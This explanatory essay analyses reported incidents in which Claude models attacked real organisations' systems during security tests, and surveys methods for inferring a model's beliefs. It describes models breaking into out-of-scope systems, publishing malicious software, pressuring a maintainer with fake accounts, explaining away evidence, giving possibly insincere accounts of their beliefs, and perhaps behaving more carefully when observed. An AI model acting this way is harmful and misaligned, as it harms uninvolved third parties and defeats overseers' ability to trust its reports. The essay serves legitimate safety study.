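Anthropic has run experiments of this kind on real failures. In 2026 it discovered that several Claude models had broken into real organisations' computers during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a made-up company's machine and retrieve a piece of hidden text, the flag. Each model was told in its prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security lab that built the tests. As each run went on, the model therefore met more and more evidence against a claim in its prompt.

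Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three incidents on 30 July. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident, from January. A search of about 481 million transcripts had found no others as serious.

| Model | What it did | What it took its targets to be | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
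| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed | Parts of a simulated internet | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system after its assigned target shut down | Parts of a sealed replica of the internet | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took user records from a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | A real company that was part of the exercise | In the run studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
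| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Entered a third party's machine | Parts of the exercise | It used up its token budget |

The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so failed, and it tried seven more times later in the run. It never described its surroundings as simulated, and only 1% of its reasoning passages considered that the machines might belong to an unrelated third party. Anthropic has studied this incident in less depth than the other three, so the experiments below concern only those.

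### What the prompt's assurance could justify

Mythos 5 reached the internet about 30 actions into a run of nearly 1,900. At that point, either the prompt was wrong about internet access or the test's designers had built an imitation internet. The prompt's assurance made real access unlikely, but a large imitation is also unlikely, so the right conclusion depends on which is less likely.

Suppose that one sealed test in 1,000 has a leak, and that one in 20 includes a few imitation websites. A model that finds a working software registry should then be 98% sure that the registry is an imitation. But Mythos 5 later found email providers, phone services and a payment company's checkout page. If only one test in 100,000 imitates all of these, the odds become 100 to 1 in favour of the real internet. With these illustrative figures, the assurance justifies the model's first conclusion, but that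 conclusion is almost certainly wrong a few hundred actions later.

At action 81, the model considered that the internet might be real, noting that the registry's protection against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action, it reasoned that publishing its package on the real registry would be a real attack and unacceptable, but then decided it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated. According to Anthropic, one reason it gave was that it did not recognise the certificate authorities (organisations that vouch for the identity of websites) behind its connections, although they were genuine. The other was that the systems showed the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged.

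The second reason involves the same mistake Gemini 3 made, assuming that the year was earlier than it was. That assumption may also explain the unfamiliar certificates. A wrong prior about the date could have contributed to a wrong belief about the internet, even though the prompt supplied the main assumption.

Mythos 5 never systematically tested its conclusion afterwards. When outside systems began to install the package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise. Anthropic believes they belonged to security companies that scan new software. Mythos 5 could have explained away any observation like this and kept its belief, just as the copying agent kept believing its data were intact by supposing that the monitor was stuck.

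### The same evidence without the context

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence by showing separate instances of the model one tool output at a time, without the rest of the transcript. These instances judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly identified new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only three of its actions (1%). It described the output as part of the simulation in 72% and did not address the question in the other 27%. Anthropic concludes that the context biased how the model interpreted the outputs.

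However, the separate instances had not read the prompt's assurance. A strong prior can hide a correct update, as it did with the agents that analysed altered scientific data. Suppose an output is ten times as probable from a real system as from a simulation. An instance that starts with even odds will become 91% sure that the system is real, while one that starts 99% sure that it is a simulation will still be 91% sure of that. The separate instances were also asked the question directly, while the original model could ignore it.

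So part of the gap between 79% and 1% could come from the correct use of a strong prior. But a prior doesn't change which hypothesis a piece of evidence supports. A careful reasoner that believed it was in a simulation would still have noticed how many outputs counted against that belief, and would have become less confident as they accumulated. A second independent output of the same strength would bring the instance that started out 99% sure of a simulation to even odds, and a third would make it 91% sure that the internet was real.

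The outputs may not have been independent, since a good enough simulation would produce all of them. That limits their combined weight, but the limit is higher the rarer such simulations are, and a working copy of much of the internet should be very rare. A better comparison would give fresh instances the original prompt along with each output, leaving out only the model's own earlier reasoning and actions. This would show how much of the gap the assurance explains.

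Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers that acknowledged this peaked at about 88% soon after the model committed to publishing the package, around action 70. It then stayed near 60% until about action 170 and dropped to about 15% by action 250.

The assurance in the prompt did not change and most of the evidence favoured the real internet, so correct updating should have increased Mythos 5's doubts about the simulation or at least left them unchanged. A strong prior therefore does not explain why those doubts fell. They may have fallen because the transcript was filling up with the model's own statements that the internet was simulated. Gemma 3 treated its own visible answer as new evidence that the answer was right, and Mythos 5 may have done something similar over hundreds of actions.

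The agent's software replaced earlier parts of the transcript with a summary twice, at about actions 870 and 1,690. After the first summary, acknowledgement fell to nearly zero and was still near zero when the model published the package. After the second, it jumped to about 40% and then settled around 30%. The summaries contained no new evidence about the internet, so the model's stated belief evidently depended on how past events were presented in its context, much as the weight models gave the coin tosses depended on whether they saw a record or a summary.

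### Changing the evidence

These comparisons show only what the model said, so Anthropic used resampling to see what would have changed its actions. Resampling means rerunning a model from a chosen point in a transcript, often with the evidence edited. The researchers chose action 58, when Mythos 5 was still exploring, and action 67, when it was about to commit to its plan. They edited the preceding output or added a new one, for example with details of a real or fake certificate, and let the model continue for five turns.

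Adding evidence of a real system at action 67 made the model more likely to say its target might be real, from about 11% of reruns to 88%. It acted outside its sandbox, the sealed area meant for the test, in about 45% of reruns with or without that evidence. At action 58, it did so in 74 to 89% of reruns, whether the added evidence pointed to a real system, a fake one or neither.

The model may seem not to care whether its targets are real because it still thinks that unlikely. A model whose estimate rose from 1% to 5% could start saying the targets "might be real" without changing its decision. The edits also had less effect on whether the model acknowledged that its actions might affect real people or systems. It did so in 3% of reruns with fake evidence, 10% with none and 17% with real evidence, and the last two figures were too uncertain to tell apart.

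A low estimate that the target is real does not make carrying on reasonable, though. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 at action 81 how likely it was that its target was real outside infrastructure, it answered 5%. By the threshold rule described earlier, carrying on at 5% makes sense only if harming a real third party is less than 19 times as bad as needlessly giving up on an exercise. Mythos 5 defended its next step partly on the grounds that opening a throwaway account was not itself the harmful act, which is fair as far as that step goes, but the account's purpose was to publish the package. If 5% was an honest estimate, the model's prior does not excuse what it went on to do.

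Stronger evidence did change the model's behaviour. When the researchers added a line to the output saying that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never published the package by its original route. In 22% of these reruns, it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead. So whether its targets were real had some effect on what the model did. Its reactions to the weaker and stronger evidence are consistent with a strong belief that it was in a simulation, a high threshold for stopping, or both.

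Another experiment is harder to explain by a belief that the environment was simulated. The researchers inserted a user message telling the model that only the systems named in the task were in scope and to leave all others alone. They varied how many turns the model took between this reminder and the start of the rerun.

| Turns since the reminder | Reruns in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
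| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The reminder contained no evidence about whether the internet was real. A model certain it was in a simulation could still follow the reminder, because a simulated system can also be out of scope. Mythos 5 usually did follow the reminder when it came last. The instruction was equally valid three turns later, and the model had no reason to become more certain of the simulation in that time. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect", in which a model keeps doing something because it has already been doing it. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents.

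The experiment may overstate the effect. The turns after the reminder presumably came from the original run, which had no reminder, so the edited transcript showed the model disregarding an instruction several times. The model could have inferred that the instruction did not apply, or followed the example of its earlier turns. A model that received the reminder during a live run and obeyed it at first might keep obeying it longer.

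### The research model's mistaken investigation

The internal research model, which Anthropic considers roughly as capable as Mythos 5, spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet it had reached was real. It had gone online while searching for its assigned target, which had shut down automatically after 24 hours. Some test results pointed to a real system, such as a certificate that exactly matched the genuine one, but others, such as implausibly fast replies, seemed to point to a fake. The model concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet.

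Separate instances that saw each piece of evidence alone judged 66% of it to favour the real internet. During the investigation, the model had judged 31% that way, called 38% signs of a simulation and called 24% ambiguous. This comparison is fairer than the one for Mythos 5 because the model was explicitly considering the question. But some evidence is meaningful only in context. In one case, the model was suspicious because a request that had worked earlier now failed, and a separate instance shown only the failure could not have known about the earlier success.

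When the researchers reran the investigation, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time. When they gave it only unambiguous evidence of a real internet, it interpreted the evidence correctly and never attacked. But it always went on to look for other targets that might be simulated. This search is dangerous even if the model is usually right about each target, because a model that correctly recognises a real system nine times in ten has a 65% chance of mistaking at least one of ten real systems for a simulation.

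Near the end of the run, the model recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. In July, Anthropic had described this as a cautiously hopeful sign that more advanced models might respond better. But in reruns from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have a 50% chance of stopping within about 120 more actions. If it kept going for the same reasons each time, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

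The 5.5% stopping rate depended on the evidence, since it fell to zero when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictional one. They also wrote the start of the model's reasoning for it. The model always stopped when that text said the situation was real, never stopped when it said the internet was simulated, and stopped 14% of the time when it was neutral. The model's main failure was in reaching the conclusion that the situation was real, since it acted on that conclusion once its reasoning stated it firmly. With Mythos 5 at action 67, by contrast, talk of a possibly real target left the rate of action unchanged.

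The pressure to finish the task may have affected how the model read the evidence. The researchers added an instruction that let it end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. It then quit within four turns in every rerun that started when its target disappeared, and within ten turns in 40% of reruns that started from its investigation. This evidence is indirect, since the model could have quit because its target was gone and not because it suspected that other systems were real. But it does show that the model would have avoided much of the later trouble if the original test had included this instruction.

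When asked about its investigation, the research model also admitted at least some bias in every answer, and in 28% of answers it changed its conclusion and said the internet was real. But the questioner had already told the model that it was explaining away results that suggested a real system. Models often give way to objections, even wrong ones, so these admissions may partly be deference to the questioner.

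### A real company that was supposedly taking part

After failing to find the flag on the intended system, Opus 4.7 came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one and attacked it. When Anthropic asked at various points in the attack whether this was a real operating company, Opus 4.7 said yes 89% of the time, but it also said 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the company's system. It assumed the target was part of the exercise because the company had the right name and the model could reach it from the exercise.

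This makes Opus 4.7 a useful comparison, because its decision to interact with the company's system depended on whether access was permitted, and evidence that the company was real had no effect on it. The model interacted with the system in about 69% of reruns. When the researchers added a domain registration record showing that the company had existed for years, the share was 67%. A notice from the system saying that access was not permitted cut the share to about 23%, and almost all of those interactions involved only reading data. A firmer note in the user's turn reduced it to zero.

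Opus 4.7 had already accepted what the registration record showed, so an experimenter who had tried only that record might have wrongly concluded that the model ignored evidence. Its actions depended on its assumption about permission, but only 1.5% of the reruns included reasoning that questioned who owned the system or who had authorised the attack.

It also assigned its assumption less probability than its yes-or-no answers suggest. When Anthropic asked it to divide its probability among three explanations, it gave on average 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to a system built for the exercise and 25% to an unrelated real company. Continuing with a 25% chance of attacking an unrelated company makes sense only if such an attack is less than three times as bad as stopping unnecessarily. As with Mythos 5, a mistaken belief explains part of the behaviour,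 and the rest comes from how little weight the model gave the risk.

### A false belief or biased reasoning

Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mainly to a false belief. The prompt had said there was no internet access, so the models concluded, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they found were simulated. Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. News reports repeated this account of the models' beliefs. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), for example, said that Mythos 5 published its package "believing it was part of a simulation".

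In September, Anthropic withdrew this interpretation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements about them. It instead attributed the incidents to biased reasoning, which is interpreting evidence selectively to justify what a model is already doing, and recklessness, which is a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

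Under the new account, Mythos 5 could have sincerely held a false belief that it reached through biased reasoning. But Anthropic also suspects that the model's stated confidence may not have been entirely genuine, mainly because the model gave contradictory answers. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. After giving the 5% estimate at action 81, for example, it called the figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

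A strong prior cannot explain these retreats, because being asked to justify an action is no evidence that the action is safe. Anthropic argues that at least one of two contradictory answers cannot be an honest report of the model's beliefs. This assumes that the model had one stable belief. Weaker models in Smolin and Wilder's study had no single decision threshold, and the coin experiments suggest that a model may form a new estimate each time it answers. Both answers could then be sincere, with the second biased by the need to defend what the model was doing.

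Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when the researchers presented the question as a private note that operators would not read (27%, compared with 13%). The model may withhold doubts from people, or the promise of privacy may have prompted a confession by suggesting that the questioner expected one. It acknowledged harm slightly less often straight after a dangerous action than after a harmless one (13% and 17%), but the difference is too small to support a firm conclusion.

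The model's internal activity provides even weaker evidence. Anthropic applied its natural language autoencoder to 234 actions in which Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated. In 44 of them (19%), the tool's descriptions of this activity indicated a real environment, although the surrounding text expressed no doubt that it was simulated. The tool can invent content, and a representation of "this looks real" could be a possibility the model considered and rejected. Anthropic regards these results as inconclusive on their own.

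The evidence for recklessness is stronger than that for insincerity because it does not depend on knowing what the model believed. Mythos 5 continued after estimating a probability of harm high enough that it should have stopped, and it disregarded a clear rule within a few turns. The evidence for biased reasoning is between the two in strength. The prompt's assurance could explain some of the gap in the isolation comparison, but not a decline in doubt as contrary evidence accumulated.

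### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Anthropic both trained these models and carried out this analysis. It has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, with access to its transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. METR does not appear to have published any findings yet. The closest thing to an independent check comes from a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body.

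AISI gave Mythos 5 a similar exercise in July, but with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, but the attempt failed.

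Here the model gave up part of the simulation hypothesis and attacked anyway. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes its reasoning that it was probably 2026 after all and that GitHub, which hosted the project, was "genuinely real". It still concluded that the project's developers were part of the exercise. The model replaced one explanation under which the attack was harmless with another, as Gershman's account of auxiliary hypotheses would predict.

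The timing of a warning seems to have mattered a lot. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of Anthropic's reruns. When the researchers first edited the model's own notes to warn that it could harm real people, the rate fell to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of reruns, and in only 5% when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real.

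If a strong prior were the whole explanation, a warning should have roughly the same effect before and after the attack begins. But the two interventions differed in more than timing, because the early warning appeared in the model's own notes, which it may trust more than evidence from elsewhere. According to Infobae, Anthropic thinks those notes also kept the attack going, because the model took its record of progress as confirmation that its approach was valid.

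AISI ran its own experiments in simulated versions of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often concluded that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. According to Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5*, telling the model plainly that the target was a real person unconnected to the test did not reduce the rate of attacks.

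That last result seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that an unambiguous statement stopped Mythos 5 from publishing its package. The results may differ because AISI's statement was false, since the whole exercise was a simulation, and the model may have had grounds to disbelieve it. If so, its answers about harm might have resembled those of models that repeat the year in their prompt while using verb tenses that imply a different one. But this would not explain why its stated reasons were invalid, because a model that had really detected a simulation should have been able to point to something that gave it away.

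Järviniemi and colleagues found similar, though less pronounced, behaviour in models from several companies. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model says it is in a simulation. This follows from the ambiguity in the incidents, because a model's belief that nothing is real may come from its wish to continue and so is not an independent excuse for continuing.

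Anthropic faced the same ambiguity when it tested newer models in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models do better because of improved training or because they are more aware of being tested. Tests that the models can recognise as simulations cannot easily settle this, because a model that is more careful with real systems and one that is more careful when observed could behave the same way in them.

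## Inferring a prior from behaviour

Anthropic found what changed Claude models' behaviour by showing them isolated pieces of evidence and rerunning edited transcripts, but this did not quantify any prior. Researchers can estimate a model's prior, or check whether the model behaves as if it had one, in four main ways. They can fit a Bayesian model to its predictions, feed its inferences back to it as data, test whether its updates are predictable, or compare its statements with its actions and internal activity.

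### Fitting a Bayesian model to predictions

For the first method, a researcher gives the model evidence in stages, records its prediction at each stage, and looks for the prior that would lead a Bayesian reasoner to the same predictions. Suppose an agent learns which of a monitor's warnings were genuine, and gives these probabilities that the next one will be:

| Warnings so far | Genuine | Probability that the next is genuine |
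|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20% |
| 5 | 4 | 40% |
| 10 | 7 | 45% |
| 20 | 13 | 50% |

If the agent has a Beta(α, β) prior with weight w = α + β, the first row means that α = 0.2w. The second row then gives

(0.2w + 4) / (w + 5) = 0.4

so w = 10 and the prior is Beta(2,8). The last two rows check the fit, since this prior predicts 9/20 and 15/30. Real predictions are noisy, so a researcher would choose the α and β that come closest to all the rows at once.

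The fit assumes that the agent counts each outcome as one observation. An agent that started from Beta(1,4) and counted each outcome as half an observation would produce the same table. After five warnings, for example, it would predict (1 + 2)/(5 + 2.5), which is also 40%. More predictions of this kind would not distinguish the two agents. Forgetting is easier to detect because it makes the order of the evidence matter. This allowed Gupta and colleagues to estimate a forgetting factor for each of their models.

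When a model is compared with an observer that has one fixed prior, a difference in priors can look like faulty updating. This may have happened with the smaller models, whose predictions Samanta and colleagues found too close to 50%. After 75 heads in 100 tosses, their observer, which starts from a Beta(1,1) prior, gives heads a probability of 74.5%. An observer that started from Beta(50,50) would give 62.5% and would also be updating correctly. The larger models' overshooting needs another explanation, because no Beta prior centred on 50% leads to a prediction above 75% after these tosses.

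*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) fits a model in which evidence grows in proportion to the number of examples raised to a power below one. This choice can greatly change the inferred prior. With a power of one half, seven warnings count as 2.6. If each full warning has a likelihood ratio of 3, a copying agent with a prior of 1 in 1,000 ends at a 1.8% probability of corruption, compared with 69% if every warning counts in full. A researcher who saw the 1.8% and assumed that every warning had counted in full would infer a prior of about 1 in 120,000.

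The whole learning curve is more informative than its end point. When the researchers steered a model's internal activity towards a concept, the curve shifted to the left, meaning that the model needed fewer examples to learn the concept. A higher prior would also shift the curve to the left, while a larger likelihood ratio would make it steeper.

*AutoElicit* (2024) extends the approach to predictions that depend on several inputs. The researchers ask a language model to predict outcomes for many inputs, fit a simple rule such as a linear equation to its answers, and treat the fitted coefficients as evidence of its prior. They can check whether this prior matches the one the model states when asked. The coefficients are only weak evidence of the prior if the model isn't using a linear rule.

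### Feeding a model's inferences back to it

Any single answer mixes a model's prior with the data in the question. Iterated in-context learning removes the influence of the original data by generating new data from the model's own answers. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) adapted this method from experiments on people and used it to estimate models' priors, including those about male lifespans.

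1. Tell the model a man's current age and ask how long he will live.
2. Pick a new age at random between 1 and the answer.
3. Ask the same question about a man of the new age, and repeat.
4. Run many such chains and treat the distribution of their final answers as the prior.

The copying agent can show why the chains settle on the prior. Suppose it starts with a 20% probability of corruption and assumes that the monitor warns on 90% of corrupted batches and 30% of intact ones. It then gives corruption a probability of 43% after a warning and 3.4% after a silence. Suppose it also samples its answers from this posterior, so that it answers "corrupted" after 43% of warnings. In each round, the researcher generates a warning or a silence to fit the agent's last answer. If every chain starts from "corrupted", the share of "corrupted" answers is 39% after one round, 24% after two, 21% after three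 and 20% after four. If every chain starts from "intact", the share is 15% after one round, 19% after two and 20% after three.

The general argument takes one line. Let p(h) be the prior for a hypothesis h, and suppose the answers across many chains already follow it. Data d generated from those answers then appear with their overall probability p(d), and the next answers have the distribution

Σ_d p(d) p(h|d) = Σ_d p(d|h) p(h) = p(h)

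Another round therefore leaves the distribution unchanged. As long as the data never completely reveal the answer that produced them, the influence of each chain's starting point also gradually fades to zero.

This argument fails for an agent that always gives the more probable answer. Such an agent answers "intact" even after a warning, because 43% is less than half, so every chain ends at "intact" and the researcher infers a prior of zero when the actual prior is 20%. The method also fails if the researcher's way of generating data differs from the agent's evidence model. If the agent thinks the monitor warns on only 10% of intact batches, while the researcher generates warnings for 30% of them, the chains settle at 38% rather than 20%.

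Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds with GPT-4. The model's most common final answers matched those from experiments on people for lifespans, film earnings and four other everyday quantities. The researchers judged the match by eye because the human data existed only as published graphs. The full distributions sometimes differed, most clearly for the lengths of pharaohs' reigns, which people overestimate and GPT-4 estimated more realistically.

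They also tested whether a recovered prior could predict further answers. They gave GPT-4 data on how often a gene was active with and without a protein, and asked it to estimate the protein's effect. A Bayesian model with the recovered prior predicted these estimates only modestly better than one with a flat prior. For proteins that might activate the gene, its predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's answers, compared with 0.85 for the flat prior. For proteins that might suppress the gene, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the recovered prior had a slightly larger typical error.

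The method can also produce estimates where a model avoids giving a direct answer. Zhu and Griffiths obtained median dates of 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a colony on Mars. For superhuman AI, they told GPT-4 when human-level AI had arrived and asked when superhuman AI would follow. They then drew the arrival date for the next round uniformly at random between 2024 and GPT-4's answer. If GPT-4 expected superhuman AI to follow soon after human-level AI, its evidence model differed from theirs, and 2042 would not be the median of its prior.

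For coins, GPT-4's chains moved towards 0% and 100% heads, as if its prior put most of the weight on coins that land the same way every time. In *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, Cui and Yu (2025) showed that a model without such a prior could produce this pattern. Suppose a model is given k heads in ten tosses and always predicts 10k heads in the next 100. Chance then moves the number of heads up or down from round to round until it reaches 0 or 10, where it stays. The expected number never changes, so a chain that starts with seven heads has a 70% chance of ending at all heads. Cui and Yu call the resulting distribution a "false prior".

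They recommend repeating the procedure from different starting points, since a model that samples from its posterior should reach the same distribution each time. GPT-4o mini failed this check, and its results closely followed the formula for the fixed rule. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku passed, with distributions centred near 50% heads. Every model passed the check on life expectancy.

However, even when chains from every start end in the same place, that place may not reflect the model's prior. GPT-4o's coin chains all ended near 100% heads, but Cui and Yu attribute this to the model's tendency to avoid predicting zero heads, which left only one place for the chains to get stuck. Newer reasoning models may have the same problem as GPT-4o mini. When Li and colleagues let three models reason about coin tosses, the models nearly always calculated a single proportion, so in this procedure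 they would probably behave more like the fixed rule than like samplers.

### Testing for predictable changes of mind

A Bayesian reasoner expects new evidence to leave its probability unchanged on average. The agent that assigns a 20% probability to corruption expects a warning with a probability of 42%, which would raise its estimate to 43%, and silence with a probability of 58%, which would lower it to 3.4%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two estimates average 20%. Statisticians call a quantity with this property a martingale. If a model clearly fails a test for this property, that suggests no single prior explains its behaviour, though the test doesn't reveal what a model's prior is.

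*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested older models, including Llama 2 and GPT-4, by giving them 50 coin tosses and having them generate more. The generated tosses contain no new information about the coin, so a Bayesian that considers the order of the tosses irrelevant should give the same average chance of heads for the hundredth generated toss as for the first. Most models passed when the test covered 25 generated tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures were more frequent when it covered 100. In a similar test with numbers drawn from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed.

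Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. They also pointed out that small lapses accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of a lapse at each step has a 22% chance of at least one over 25 steps and a 63% chance over 100. The coin results are therefore compatible with a model that is approximately Bayesian over short stretches. A model that expected the coin to become fairer over time could also fail the test while reasoning correctly.

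If a model passes, we can infer the weight of its prior from the sequences it generates. In long sequences from a reasoner with a Beta(1,1) prior, the share of heads could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. With a Beta(50,50) prior, the share would lie between 40 and 60% in about 95% of sequences.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, brought the test to ordinary reasoning. Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, reasoned about forecasting questions, debates from a Reddit forum and whether a conference would accept a paper. A separate model read each step of the reasoning and scored how probable the first model seemed to consider a claim. The researchers then fitted

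change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant

For a Bayesian, M should be zero. If M is 0.1, a belief of 80% tends to rise by 6 points more than a belief of 20%, a pattern He and colleagues call entrenchment. M was positive in 51 of the 54 setups in which a model reasoned alone, averaging 0.04 for forecasting, 0.09 for papers and 0.10 for debates. Asking models to think critically barely reduced M. Setups with M further from zero produced less accurate forecasts, although this correlation doesn't establish that entrenchment caused the errors.

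A wrong prior can distort the score even when the updating is perfect. Suppose a model assigns a 20% probability to claims that are true 40% of the time and an 80% probability to claims that are true 60% of the time, then sees conclusive evidence for or against each one. Its beliefs will rise by an average of 20 percentage points in the first group and fall by an average of 20 in the second, so M will be −0.67. The model will seem to overreact, although only its starting beliefs were wrong.

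Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* that measurement error has a similar effect. If the judge scores an earlier belief too high, the next change will look like a fall. If true beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 points and independent errors have a standard deviation of 10, a perfect Bayesian would have an M of −0.2. These errors push M down, so they cannot explain He and colleagues' positive scores.

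After correcting for such errors, Akke and colleagues found the opposite of entrenchment in five newer models, whose beliefs moved too far in response to new data. The models chose experiments in biology, chemistry and materials science in batches, seeing each batch's results before choosing the next. The overreaction was largest after the first batch, and it occurred whether the prompt named the chemicals, only described them or replaced them with meaningless codes.

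He and colleagues' models had mainly their own reasoning to work from, while Akke and colleagues' models received new results. A model may become more fixed in its view when reasoning alone and still overreact to new data, much as Gemma 3 became more confident when it saw its own answer but gave too much weight to an adviser's objection. Wrong priors may also explain some of the apparent overreaction, because correcting for measurement error doesn't remove their effect.

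### Comparing statements, actions and internal activity

In the fourth method, the researcher looks for the same belief in the model's answers, actions and internal activity. The researcher creates a situation with a hidden fact, asks the model about it, and records what the model does. The researcher also trains a probe, a simple formula that estimates the hidden fact from the network's internal activity.

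*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* applies this method to three open models in games with hidden information. In four of five tasks, probes estimated the hidden information, such as an opponent's card, more accurately than the models did when asked. In a repeated game with two choices, the best reply to the probe's estimate of the opponent's strategy would also have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Someone who inferred the models' beliefs from their moves would have underestimated how much information the models had.

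It is less clear that the models held these beliefs and failed to act on them. The opponent's strategy is little more than how often the opponent has chosen each option, and a similar formula applied to the raw game history did nearly as well as the probe. For facts that require more inference, such as what type of opponent the model faces, that formula stayed near chance, so the network must have computed some of the answer itself. When the researchers pushed the internal activity towards a different belief about the opponent's strategy, the model's play moved in the expected direction in only about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance.

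To check that their probes weren't finding patterns in noise, Balcells and colleagues shuffled the beliefs that the probes had to recover, and the probes failed almost completely. In most of their processes, different beliefs could lead to the same prediction for the next letter, so the probes could detect differences in belief that didn't show up in the predictions. However, they took their main measurements after 15,000 letters, when an initial prior should have had almost no influence. Probes did less well near the start of a sequence, where a prior matters most.

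Measuring a prior with a probe is also difficult because the probe learns the base rate in its training data. If half of the training transcripts involve corrupted data, the probe will give a reading near 50% before the first warning, whatever the agent expects. The change in the reading from one warning to the next is therefore more informative than its initial level.

Actions can also mislead when a model is bad at doing what it intends. Akke and colleagues found that models' stated beliefs agreed fairly well with beliefs inferred from their choices (a correlation of 0.76). The models mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning texts, but they kept choosing experiments close to those already in their context, and a stronger intention to explore did not lead to more novel choices. Similarly, an agent might set out to look for corruption but run a check that could never find it, which an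 observer could mistake for indifference.

### Why one record of behaviour is not enough

The earlier examples showed that an agent's prior can trade off against its costs. It can also trade off against the evidence model. If the warnings are independent, the agent stops at the first warning n for which

prior odds × Lⁿ × r > 1

where L is the likelihood ratio of each warning and r is the relative cost of missing a problem, as before. An agent with prior odds of 1 to 999, L = 3 and r = 9 stops at the fifth warning. So does an agent with the same r, L = 9 and a prior of about 1 in 111,000. The second agent thinks corruption is much rarer but considers each warning much stronger evidence.

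*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) takes as an axiom that a less informative signal must leave beliefs closer to the prior. This gives a way to check an agent's consistency, because an agent that carries on after a reliable warning should also carry on after a less reliable one in the same situation. If it often carries on after the reliable warning but stops after the less reliable one, no prior explains its behaviour.

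A researcher can separate the terms by changing one of them by a known amount. Multiplying the odds of corruption by ten makes the agent stop ln 10 / ln L warnings earlier, which is about two warnings if L is 3, one if L is 9 and 24 if L is 1.1. The researcher can therefore infer from the shift how much evidence the agent thinks each warning provides, as long as the agent accepts the new odds.

### A test for repeated warnings

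A test of this idea on the copying agent has four factors: how often copies are corrupted, how reliable the monitor is, whether the warnings come from independent checks, and how much would be lost by stopping. For each factor, the researcher either leaves the fact unstated, so that the agent has to rely on its own assumption, or establishes it with evidence. This gives 16 conditions, each with up to ten warnings.

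Suppose corruption affects one copy in 1,000, each warning has a likelihood ratio of 3, the checks are independent, and missing corruption is nine times as bad as stopping needlessly. An agent that assumes all four of these facts should stop at the fifth warning. The table shows when four other agents would stop, each of which gets one fact wrong.

| Agent's differing assumption | No facts established | Base rate established | Reliability established | Independence established | Costs established |
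|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption affects 1 copy in 100,000 | 9th | **5th** | 9th | 9th | 9th |
| Each warning has a likelihood ratio of 1.1 | 50th | 50th | **5th** | 50th | 50th |
| Later warnings only repeat the first | Never | Never | Never | **5th** | Never |
| Missing corruption is a quarter as bad as stopping | 8th | 8th | 8th | 8th | **5th** |

Each agent changes its behaviour only when the researcher corrects the particular assumption it has wrong. The first has a low prior, the second and third think the warnings are weak evidence, but for different reasons, and the fourth believes the warnings but is willing to carry on anyway. Without the corrections, the researcher could not tell the second and third agents apart within ten warnings.

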